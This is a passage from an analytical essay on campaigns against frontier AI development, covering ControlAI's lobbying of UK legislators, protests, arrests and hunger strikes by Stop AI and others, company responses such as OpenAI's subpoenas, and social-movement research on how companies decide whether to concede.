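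lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose the conflict of interest. The speed still looks impressive, but their comparison also shows how far a list of names can be from a law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, won 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, 64% of the Commons, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. It also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI had roughly 46 MPs, or 7%.

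In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was trying to add a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea.

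ControlAI also drafted the superintelligence bill that Sobel introduced that month. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

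The signatures have led to debates, an amendment and a bill, but not to a change in the law. There is no known division (a recorded vote) on either proposal to show how many supporters would defy their party's whips. Signing a statement about a promise already in Labour's manifesto is much easier for a Labour MP than voting against a Labour government.

Ministers' answers changed little as the list grew. In December 2025 the government said existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The following month a minister declined to give a timetable for an AI bill, in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May a minister asked about moving beyond voluntary commitments again pointed to existing rules, along with new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief.

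One reason may be that ministers hear much more from industry than from campaigners. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The ratio doesn't measure influence, because ministers meet companies for many legitimate reasons and ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers. But it fits the wider British pattern, in which campaigners have good access to legislators and little to ministers. Burnham has since appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, but no one on record has credited the campaign with that.

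### What allies cost

Allies often support only a weaker version of a campaign's demand. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but 125 politicians signed a statement calling only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A licensing scheme that let developers continue could meet that demand. When Sobel's supporters wrote to Burnham about an actual ban, just over 70 people signed.

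Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean the government recognising superintelligence as a security threat and putting guardrails in place. It would also mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI, which is consistent with ControlAI's acceptance of most AI development. But a government could deliver the investment first and leave the guardrails for later.

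The bill shows a similar adjustment. ControlAI briefs politicians about human extinction, whereas the bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Framing the risk as a matter of national security probably helps to recruit legislators, who are used to thinking about it, but also invites the reply that Britain would be safer with its own superintelligence.

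Donors can change a group's priorities without asking it to change them, because a group that needs money tends to plan work that funders like. PauseAI's international organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and warned in mid-2026 that its funds would run out in October. A new donation then gave it about two more months. A group in that position would struggle to refuse a large gift with conditions. But clear examples of a donor changing an AI campaign's demands are hard to find, partly because such conversations are private.

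### Experts or a mass movement

Critics of expert-led campaigning say it leaves politicians with no reason to act. Transformer credits insiders with gains including safety provisions in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay parts of the Act. Few voters had asked for these measures, so politicians risked little by weakening them.

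PauseAI's leaders argue that a briefing can convince a politician that AI is dangerous, but she will still set the matter aside if acting means fighting a rich industry and none of her constituents has mentioned it. They say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them she agreed with them but needed more public support. Visible public support would make it safer for politicians to act and harder for them to back out later. PauseAI therefore wants local groups that train new organisers, so that an organised public already exists when some incident makes a pause politically possible.

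Giugni's study partly supports this argument, but less than PauseAI needs. When membership of American ecology, anti-nuclear and peace organisations grew, politicians made more statements in their favour but didn't change policy. ControlAI's record is a problem for both sides, because it recruited most of its legislators without a mass movement and then couldn't persuade ministers. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails. Letters may matter more when a politician has to cast a difficult vote than when she decides whether to sign a statement.

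The main reply to PauseAI is that the people who create political will may not control how it is used. Leicht's warning about muddying the policy debate is one version of this, but other sceptics worry more that skilled opponents will exploit that political will. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain American railways and which, on some accounts, the railways later used to suppress competition. They fear that public anger could similarly produce a pause, after which developers would win seats on the body that grants exemptions and carry on with "safety research" while the rules shut out their rivals.

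PauseAI answers that it has one clear demand, a binding international treaty, and that it can withdraw its name from any national branch that departs from its principles. This protects the organisation better than the cause, since a legislature can rewrite a demand regardless of PauseAI's charter. Keeping members focused is also difficult. A founder of the Australian branch estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances, such as data centres.

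The risk of capture is a weak reason to rely on experts alone, though, because expert-led campaigns, such as the one for SB 1047, have also had to make concessions to developers. Public anger about AI is also growing, whether or not PauseAI organises it. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes encouragement from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined allies in Parliament with broad popular support. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, 20 years after the campaign's founding committee met, and Coxon expects AI campaigners to have far less time.

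## Disruptive protest and repression

Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years have little patience for a campaign that could take twenty. Some have chained doors shut, occupied lobbies or gone on hunger strike outside a developer's office. Police, prosecutors and one developer's lawyers have made campaigning harder in response, but this repression has been mild compared with what many other movements have faced.

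### What repression does to a movement

Repression can make protesters give up, push some of them towards violence, or win them sympathy. The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed the research in 2007 and found evidence for almost every possible effect on dissent, including no effect. Researchers have learned more by asking when each result occurs.

Mark Lichbach argued in *Deterrence or Escalation?* (1987) that repression deters best when a government applies it consistently, because alternating crackdowns with concessions teaches people that protest works. He also predicted that a government that punishes peaceful protest will push some protesters towards violence. Will Moore tested this in 1998 using event records from Peru and Sri Lanka, and found that dissidents tended to switch away from whichever tactic the government had just repressed. Both countries had armed insurgencies,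 so the result may not apply to a few dozen unarmed protesters in California.

Whether repression deters activists also depends on the people around them. Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl surveyed West German opponents of nuclear power and reported in 1990 that repression directly discouraged protest. But where activists had supportive networks and thought the police action illegitimate, repression also led them to encourage one another to do more.

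Repression wins a movement sympathy from outsiders only if they hear about it and think it unjust, according to David Hess and Brian Martin's 2006 work on "backfire". Steven Barkan's *Legal Control of the Southern Civil Rights Movement* (1984) shows how authorities can avoid backfire. Police violence in Birmingham and Selma brought national outrage and federal intervention, but officials in Albany, Georgia, relied on orderly mass arrests, bail and court proceedings, and largely defeated the campaign there.

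Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that nonviolent black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s raised the Democratic presidential vote share in nearby American counties by 1.6–2.5%. Nonviolent protests influenced news coverage and public opinion most when the state or vigilantes attacked the protesters.

Companies can also repress campaigners by suing critics, demanding their documents, watching them or dismissing employees who protest. The US Constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government, not companies, so companies are freer than the government to do some of these things. State and private action also overlap, since it is usually a company or its landlord that calls the police.

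### Arrests and trials

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police offered them the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Police arrested three people for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

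Prosecutors charged one of the protesters, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours. She argued necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. Morgan (2026) recounts that Stop AI had hoped to use the trial to put the threat of extinction before a jury, and that in November 2025 an investigator had walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena.

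In June 2026 the jury rejected the necessity defence and convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices. She could pay off her fines with 128 hours of community service.

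IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* describes Kaufmyn as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. But *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, had gone to jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaching a stay-away order. Both accounts can be right if Kaufmyn was the first to serve a sentence.

Her punishment attracted more attention than her trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that no other news outlet came to the group's press conference on the opening day. When she entered jail in August, papers in Britain and India covered it, and NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's suggestion that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". That comparison leaves out the organised support behind Parks, whose penalty in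 1955 was a $14 fine. Her arrest mattered because black residents of Montgomery were organised enough to boycott the city's buses for over a year, whereas Stop AI's press conferences drew about 20 supporters.

There is little sign that the sentence deterred the group. Kaufmyn said she would continue to organise. She and her colleagues were shifting their attention from company executives to San Francisco's legislators, but she said this change began before the stay-away order. On 19 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Stop AI members blocked the entrance to its headquarters after a larger lawful rally. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that police arrested four people at the building owner's request, then released them with citations. However, reporters could not count anyone who stayed away because of Kaufmyn's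 sentence.

Other groups have had members arrested. In August 2026 police removed 13 students who had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office for two hours, according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, helped organise the protest. The students' main concerns were jobs, water and political spending.

Police have arrested people at public meetings in disputes over data centres. In December 2025, they arrested three at a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin, over a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The news site 404 Media reported that police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested a farmer in February 2026 after he spoke beyond his time limit. Such arrests probably win more sympathy than those at OpenAI's doors, because the residents were using an official channel and had inconvenienced almost nobody.

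### How severe this is

A fairly close comparison is the San Francisco case of seven pro-Palestinian protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in April 2024. The same district attorney's office sought felony convictions. The jury found them guilty of misdemeanours including false imprisonment, but the judge declared a mistrial on the felony charges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026). The heavier charges needn't reflect hostility to the cause, since blocking a bridge traps bystanders in their cars, while blocking an office on a Saturday inconveniences hardly anyone. Police also made six arrests when protesters blockaded the New York office of the data company Palantir in 2025 (Dodds, 2025, *Protesters blockade Palantir's offices calling for an end to 'totalitarian police surveillance'*). Police and prosecutors seem to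 be treating AI campaigners much like others who protest this way.

Protesters elsewhere have fared much worse. In 2024 a British judge sentenced five members of the climate group Just Stop Oil to between four and five years in prison for planning to disrupt the M25 motorway around London. The Court of Appeal later cut the sentences to between two and a half and four years. Britain banned the group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in 2025, and police then arrested more than 2,000 people for publicly supporting it. Global Witness, which monitors attacks on environmental campaigners, counted at least 142 killings worldwide in 2024.

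Barkan's findings suggest that mild treatment isn't necessarily good for a campaign. Citations and court dates take up activists' time and money but give the public little to be angry about.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's conversion from nonprofit control. NBC News counted at least seven recipients, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

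Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI sought his private communications about SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

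OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode said Musk wasn't funding it.

The explanation is partly reasonable, since a secret arrangement with Musk would have been relevant to the lawsuit. But it justifies the question about funding much better than the request for messages about a state bill. The Midas Project, unlike Encode, had also taken no part in the case. Still, lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

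A subpoena can burden its recipient whatever its purpose. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his organisation, a serious problem for a small group that publishes criticism of a rich company. Encode had a lawyer on staff, objected to the request and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never pursued it. His public account in October 2025 drew wide coverage, and even Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticised the company. This met both of Hess and Martin's conditions for backfire. The subpoena does not appear to have deterred Encode, which went on campaigning for state laws, but it may have deterred smaller groups.

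In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline company Energy Transfer more than $660 million over protests at Standing Rock, an amount the judge later cut to about $345 million. No frontier AI developer is known to have sued a campaign group for damages close to that scale.

Companies can also monitor their critics. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reported on one such project. Whether it amounts to repression depends on what the system collects. Screening public posts for threats is ordinary corporate security, but keeping files on people who organise lawful marches would give some of them a reason to stop organising.

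### Two rounds of hunger strikes

Hunger strikers impose the cost of protest on themselves and hope that the target will look responsible for it. Activists have tried this twice outside frontier developers' offices:

| | Anthropic, September 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikers | Guido Reichstadter | Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet | Elliot Callender, later joined by others |
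| Main demands | A meeting with Dario Amodei, recognition of the risk and an end to AI development | A halt if other companies also halt | An end to AI training, and 80% of cash and revenue spent lobbying for a treaty |
| Length | 30 days | About a week for Trazzi, longer for Sheremet | Ten days by 2 December, and continuing |
| Company response | None | None | No immediate reply to press questions |

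Trazzi ended his hunger strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter said he stopped because his body was beginning to shut down. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the first round, but Amodei never met Reichstadter.

DeepMind's silence is more informative than Anthropic's. Reichstadter was asking Anthropic to abandon its business, which no company would do in response to one man's hunger strike. Trazzi asked for something close to a conditional pause, a promise that would have required nothing of DeepMind unless its competitors made it too. DeepMind still ignored him, so the size of the demand can't be the whole explanation. Answering might have invited more hunger strikes, and hardly any customers or legislators were asking for an answer.

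Callender has asked for more than Trazzi did. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* lists a further demand, that Anthropic put a warning on its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone". Anthropic's shares had started trading four days before the strike began, which gave the strike a new audience of investors. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that Callender expects the company to get bad press if the fast passes 40 days. Chinese technology media have covered the strike, but after ten days there was no public sign of a concession.

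The first fasts may have helped the movement more than they advanced its demands. Reichstadter's fast inspired Trazzi's, and by March 2026 Trazzi was helping to organise a lawful march of nearly 200 people past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Most AI safety advocates still avoid tactics like hunger strikes. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of their warnings and their willingness to take drastic measures.

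### Do extreme tactics help or hurt?

Experiments on public opinion give some support to this caution. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments with a few thousand participants in all. They showed people accounts of protests by animal rights, anti-Trump, anti-abortion and other movements, and varied how extreme the tactics were. Extreme tactics included blocking roads and vandalising property.

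In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its cause less. These effects were much the same whatever people had thought of the issue beforehand. Participants tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so identified with them less.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on how radical groups affect support for moderate groups in the same movement. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether another group in the movement had radical tactics or a radical agenda.

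Radical tactics by one group increased support for a more moderate group in the same movement, but a radical agenda did not. The tactics made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, so people identified with them more. Scholars call a change in support for moderates caused by radicals a radical flank effect. The effect can be negative if the public blames moderates for what the radicals do.

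The best test outside the laboratory involves Just Stop Oil, whose members climbed gantries over the M25 for four days in November 2022. These were the protests for which the judge later jailed five organisers. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

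A rise of 2.6 points is a net gain of about 37 people in a sample that size. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, and the annual United Nations climate conference took place in the same weeks, so some of the change may have had other causes. A founder of Social Change Lab, which led the research, once worked for Extinction Rebellion. Even so, the result is what one would expect from the earlier experiments.

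These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured support for different groups. A blockade can make the public dislike the people blocking the road while making a group that only lobbies look better by comparison. Whether the movement gains overall depends on which group has the better chance of turning support into policy.

No published experiment tests this on AI campaigns. Stop AI and PauseAI both want to halt frontier development and differ mainly in tactics, which is the difference that mattered in the experiments. But the contrast can only affect people who know that both groups exist and can tell them apart. Far more people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth in 2022 than have heard of PauseAI. People may also confuse the two AI groups, because their names are similar and Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI.

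More importantly, all three studies measured opinion, not concessions. A company might give in to unpopular protesters who cost it enough money, or ignore popular ones who cost it nothing. Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, which is why they describe a dilemma rather than advising activists to avoid disruption. A chain that police cut off on a Saturday could not have cost OpenAI much, so Stop AI risked public support without gaining much leverage.

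### Violence and its effects

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after learning that a co-founder of Stop AI might want to harm its employees. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It said it had expelled him and warned the police. No attack followed. Morgan reports that he had been frustrated by the group's move towards a less alarming message, which suggests that his behaviour came more from an internal quarrel than from repression.

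In a more serious incident on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home before dawn, setting fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors allege that he intended to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The federal explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison. State charges, including two counts of attempted murder, carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). As of July, the case had not reached its preliminary hearing, and he has not been convicted.

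Gunfire hit Sam Altman's home within three days of an earlier attack on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI but did not say this of the second.

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the firebombing of Sam Altman's home the same day or soon after. Online commentators had called the suspect a PauseAI activist. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator had warned him for a message saying it was "time to actually act". PauseAI also argued that people with real fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. This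 resembles Lichbach's theory of substitution, though the suspect had such an outlet and allegedly turned to violence anyway.

The attack had little visible effect on how police treat peaceful AI protesters. The US attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change policy by force. That label could justify wider investigations of campaign groups. But prosecutors had charged Kaufmyn before the attack, and she received a short sentence two months after it. The four people arrested at Anthropic in November were cited and released.

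Its effect on public support is harder to judge. Wasow compared places where rain had and hadn't kept people off the streets in April 1968, and estimated that violent protests moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that year. But those protests were riots in more than a hundred cities, and one man's firebomb attack is much weaker evidence about a movement. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) found a generational divide in reactions, but social media posts are a poor guide to what most people think. No published poll asked the same people about AI campaigners before and after April 2026. PauseAI still recruited rapidly after the Hugging Face attack, so any damage to the movement's appeal was too small or too brief to prevent that.

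## How a company decides whether to concede

Executives at a frontier developer could publish their safety tests tomorrow without asking a legislature, and could stop publishing them a month later. Companies and governments differ as targets in several such ways:

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few executives and directors | Legislators, ministers, officials and judges |
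| Whom they answer to | Owners and investors | Voters, parties and courts |
| What they fear losing | Profit, market value, reputation, staff | Elections, office, political support |
| What access outsiders have | Little, apart from shareholder proposals at listed companies | Hearings, consultations, lawsuits, votes |
| How fast they can act | Days or weeks | Usually months or years |
| Who enforces the result | Mostly the company itself | Regulators and courts |

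Campaigns can win concessions from companies more easily because companies decide quickly, but weak enforcement also makes those concessions easier to withdraw. SSN's *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Business Socially Responsible?* (2013), a summary of research by the management scholar Brayden King, warns that campaigns for voluntary standards depend on media coverage and that the standards are easy to water down. Joint efforts by government and advocates work better. Governments can sometimes act as quickly as companies. British ministers dropped the 2020 exam algorithm within days because they could decide alone, much as a chief executive can.

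King argues in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) that disruption should matter especially against companies, because a few senior managers make the decisions and the public has few ordinary ways to reach them. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of the campaign against genetic engineering at German drug companies, makes the same point about boards, which activists can't normally enter.

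*Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy* (Walker, Martin and McCarthy, 2008) examines protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1990. It finds that campaigners' tactics depend partly on the kind of institution they face, particularly where it is vulnerable and how it can respond. An institution can repress protest, make it easier, or make it routine. A city makes protest routine by issuing permits for marches, which officials can then largely ignore. A company has no real equivalent, but it can ask the police to clear its lobby. The study explains which tactics campaigners choose, but these may not be the ones that work.

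Colli (2020), in *Politics without bureaucrats*, found that market openness mattered most in whether western European campaign groups targeted companies or governments, and that high resources led groups to target both. A group as short of money as PauseAI would struggle to do both well.

### Disruption cost and concession cost

In the conclusion of his book on the American civil rights movement, the political scientist Joseph Luders (2012) argues that the relative size of two costs generally predicts how a target will respond. The disruption cost is what the target loses if it resists and the campaign continues. The concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand, including any business or support from people who oppose the demand. A company tends to concede when the disruption cost is larger.

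*The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders 2012) also applies both costs to third parties to explain how local civil rights campaigns won concessions despite hostile white opinion. For example, a shopkeeper who was not a target could still lose trade during a boycott and might then urge the city to settle.

Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four combinations that Luders distinguishes:

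| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: firmly opposes the demand |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The costs differ from one demand to another, so a campaign can win one demand and lose another. Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign would cost a developer $60 million over the next year: $25 million in cancelled subscriptions, $20 million to replace or placate unhappy staff, and $15 million in lost contracts and public relations.

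| Demand | Cost of resisting | Cost of conceding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all safety test results | $60 million | $25 million | Concede |
| Stop frontier training for six months | $60 million | $2 billion | Refuse |

To win the pause, campaigners would have to do more than 33 times as much damage.

This assumes that conceding eliminates the whole $60 million cost. If half of the campaigners would carry on, publishing the tests saves only $30 million. If executives also expect a quick concession to attract further demands that would cost $10 million, the cost of conceding rises to $35 million, which is more than it saves, so the company refuses even to publish. A campaign therefore gains leverage if it can credibly promise to stop, which is hard for a loose coalition.

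A developer facing both demands might also publish its tests to weaken the campaign for a pause. If publishing them satisfied two-thirds of the supporters, the cost of refusing a pause would fall from $60 million to $20 million.

Something similar happened in Northern Ireland, where Turner and De Fazio tested the model. In November 1968, under pressure from civil rights marches and from London, the unionist government announced a five-point plan. It promised fairer allocation of public housing but not universal suffrage in local elections. The moderate civil rights association called a truce, while a more radical student group planned another march.

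The same case revealed a weakness in the model. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs whether he resisted or gave way, so the model predicts that he would vacillate. Instead, he opposed the movement consistently and continued for years after losing his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion have to count as costs too. This seems relevant to AI, since an executive who believes his company must build superintelligence before a less careful rival does could refuse a pause almost regardless of what the company would lose.

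But if analysts add an ideological cost only after seeing the result, their explanation has the same hindsight problem as opportunity theory. Luders estimated costs partly from internal documents, which frontier developers rarely release.

### What boycotts achieve

The best-known test of these ideas on companies is King's (2008) *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, which applies political mediation theory to corporate boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. A quarter of the boycotted companies conceded, according to the SSN profile *Brayden King*. They were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had already declined. King expected earlier falls in sales to matter in the same way, but he mentions only reputation in his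 summaries of the results, so the evidence about sales is weaker.

The 25% figure is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample included only boycotts reported in a national newspaper, and unreported ones presumably succeeded less often. Some of the concessions were also small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which was a very small thing for a car company to give up, and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses.

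Boycotts seldom work by reducing sales. In IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King points out that people keep buying out of habit and that many boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers. The best predictor of success is how much media attention a boycott creates, ahead of how many people sign a petition or stop buying.

King's 2011 study measured how much this attention hurts a company's share price. He analysed 177 of the 189 corporate targets of 133 boycotts. For each, he used the previous 239 days to predict how the share price would move with the market, then compared the prediction with the actual movement over two days. On average, share prices fell by 0.5% when activists announced a boycott and by 0.7% for each later day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

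Formal organisation, demonstrations and celebrity support all brought campaigns more coverage, but the initial fall in the share price depended mainly on the company targeted. Large companies were more exposed, and companies with plenty of spare resources were less so. A good reputation protected a company at first but then attracted reporters, so highly ranked companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. Earlier research led by King and publicised by BYU, covering 342 protests, found that share prices fell by 0.1% for every paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* and that the size of the protest made no difference.

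The 2011 study is encouraging for small AI groups, but its figures probably don't transfer well to the leading AI developers. No boycott in the study received more than six further newspaper articles, whereas these developers are in the news every day, so one more critical story adds little. Their share prices also move a lot for other reasons. A 0.7% fall would take about $12 billion off Anthropic at the $1.7 trillion valuation reported for its flotation. But its shares lost 13% between the opening and the close of their first day, and nobody could isolate a boycott's effect in a movement of that size. By 2017 King thought boycotts had become so common that companies might do better to wait for attention to fade.

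Dixon (2016), in *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, used qualitative comparative analysis to study 31 wider campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s. Far-reaching protest helped campaigners when they targeted highly visible companies and when it came with either supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. A group that newspapers ignore might therefore still win if a regulator or legislator takes its side. Dixon also found several combinations of conditions that led to outcomes the company preferred. Each combination may rest on only a few campaigns, but the general result agrees with Giugni's finding that protest alone is rarely enough to sway governments.

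### Good publicity instead of concessions

A company can also try to reduce the disruption cost without conceding anything. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute boycotted Heinz because its StarKist tuna brand used fishing methods that killed dolphins. Heinz presented itself as health-conscious and caring, but the institute's director wanted the public to see it as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins. A company attacked in this way can respond with evidence of its good character, even if that evidence is unrelated to the complaint.

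*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 cases of an American company facing a boycott and counted the press releases in which the company advertised good works, such as disaster relief, school programmes or support for the arts. Companies issued an average of 2.42 such releases in the six months before a boycott and 3.37 in the six months after, a rise of almost 40%. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. The researchers also compared these companies with similar ones that hadn't been boycotted, to check that the rise wasn't common to all companies.

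The rise in these releases was larger when a boycott received more coverage and when the company already issued many of them. But highly regarded companies with a long record of good publicity reacted less, perhaps because they felt safe. The figures don't show that publicity replaced concessions, since a company can offer both. But publicity takes little effort. A developer accused of racing towards dangerous systems could announce grants for medical research and win favourable coverage without changing any of its training runs.

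Balsiger (2014) calls this sidestepping in *Managing Protest* and lists five other responses: avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, confrontation and prevention. AI developers have used several of them. Google DeepMind ignored its hunger strikers, which is avoidance. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics amounted to confrontation, whatever their purpose, and Anthropic's reported monitoring of activists would count as prevention.

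It can be hard to tell whether a company is compromising with campaigners or sidestepping their demands. Under pressure from campaigners, large banks drew up the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social guidelines for project finance. The guidelines met some of the campaigners' demands, but they didn't cover the banks' other business or provide a way to hold banks to account.

Gestures like these may still help later campaigns. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that faced more boycotts were more likely to publish social responsibility reports or put a board committee in charge of the subject. Those that did then became more receptive to proposals from activist shareholders. The researchers think this is because reports give critics information and committees give them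 someone to hold responsible.

Nike, for instance, insisted for years that it didn't control its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and carried out more than 600 factory audits over the next five years. But the pattern may partly reflect how activists choose companies. Balsiger notes that they tend to target those that have already shown some willingness to respond.

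### How GM food campaigners found a weak point

Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry was a main reason why the campaign against genetically modified (GM) food in western Europe was so effective. By structure she means the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that can make its companies easier or harder to influence.

Companies such as Monsanto developed GM seed and sold it to farmers. Conceding would have meant abandoning a business whose worldwide sales rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and shoppers couldn't punish Monsanto directly because they bought nothing from it. But shoppers could easily switch supermarkets, and a supermarket could concede cheaply by asking its suppliers for other ingredients. Few shoppers would miss GM food because it offered them so little.

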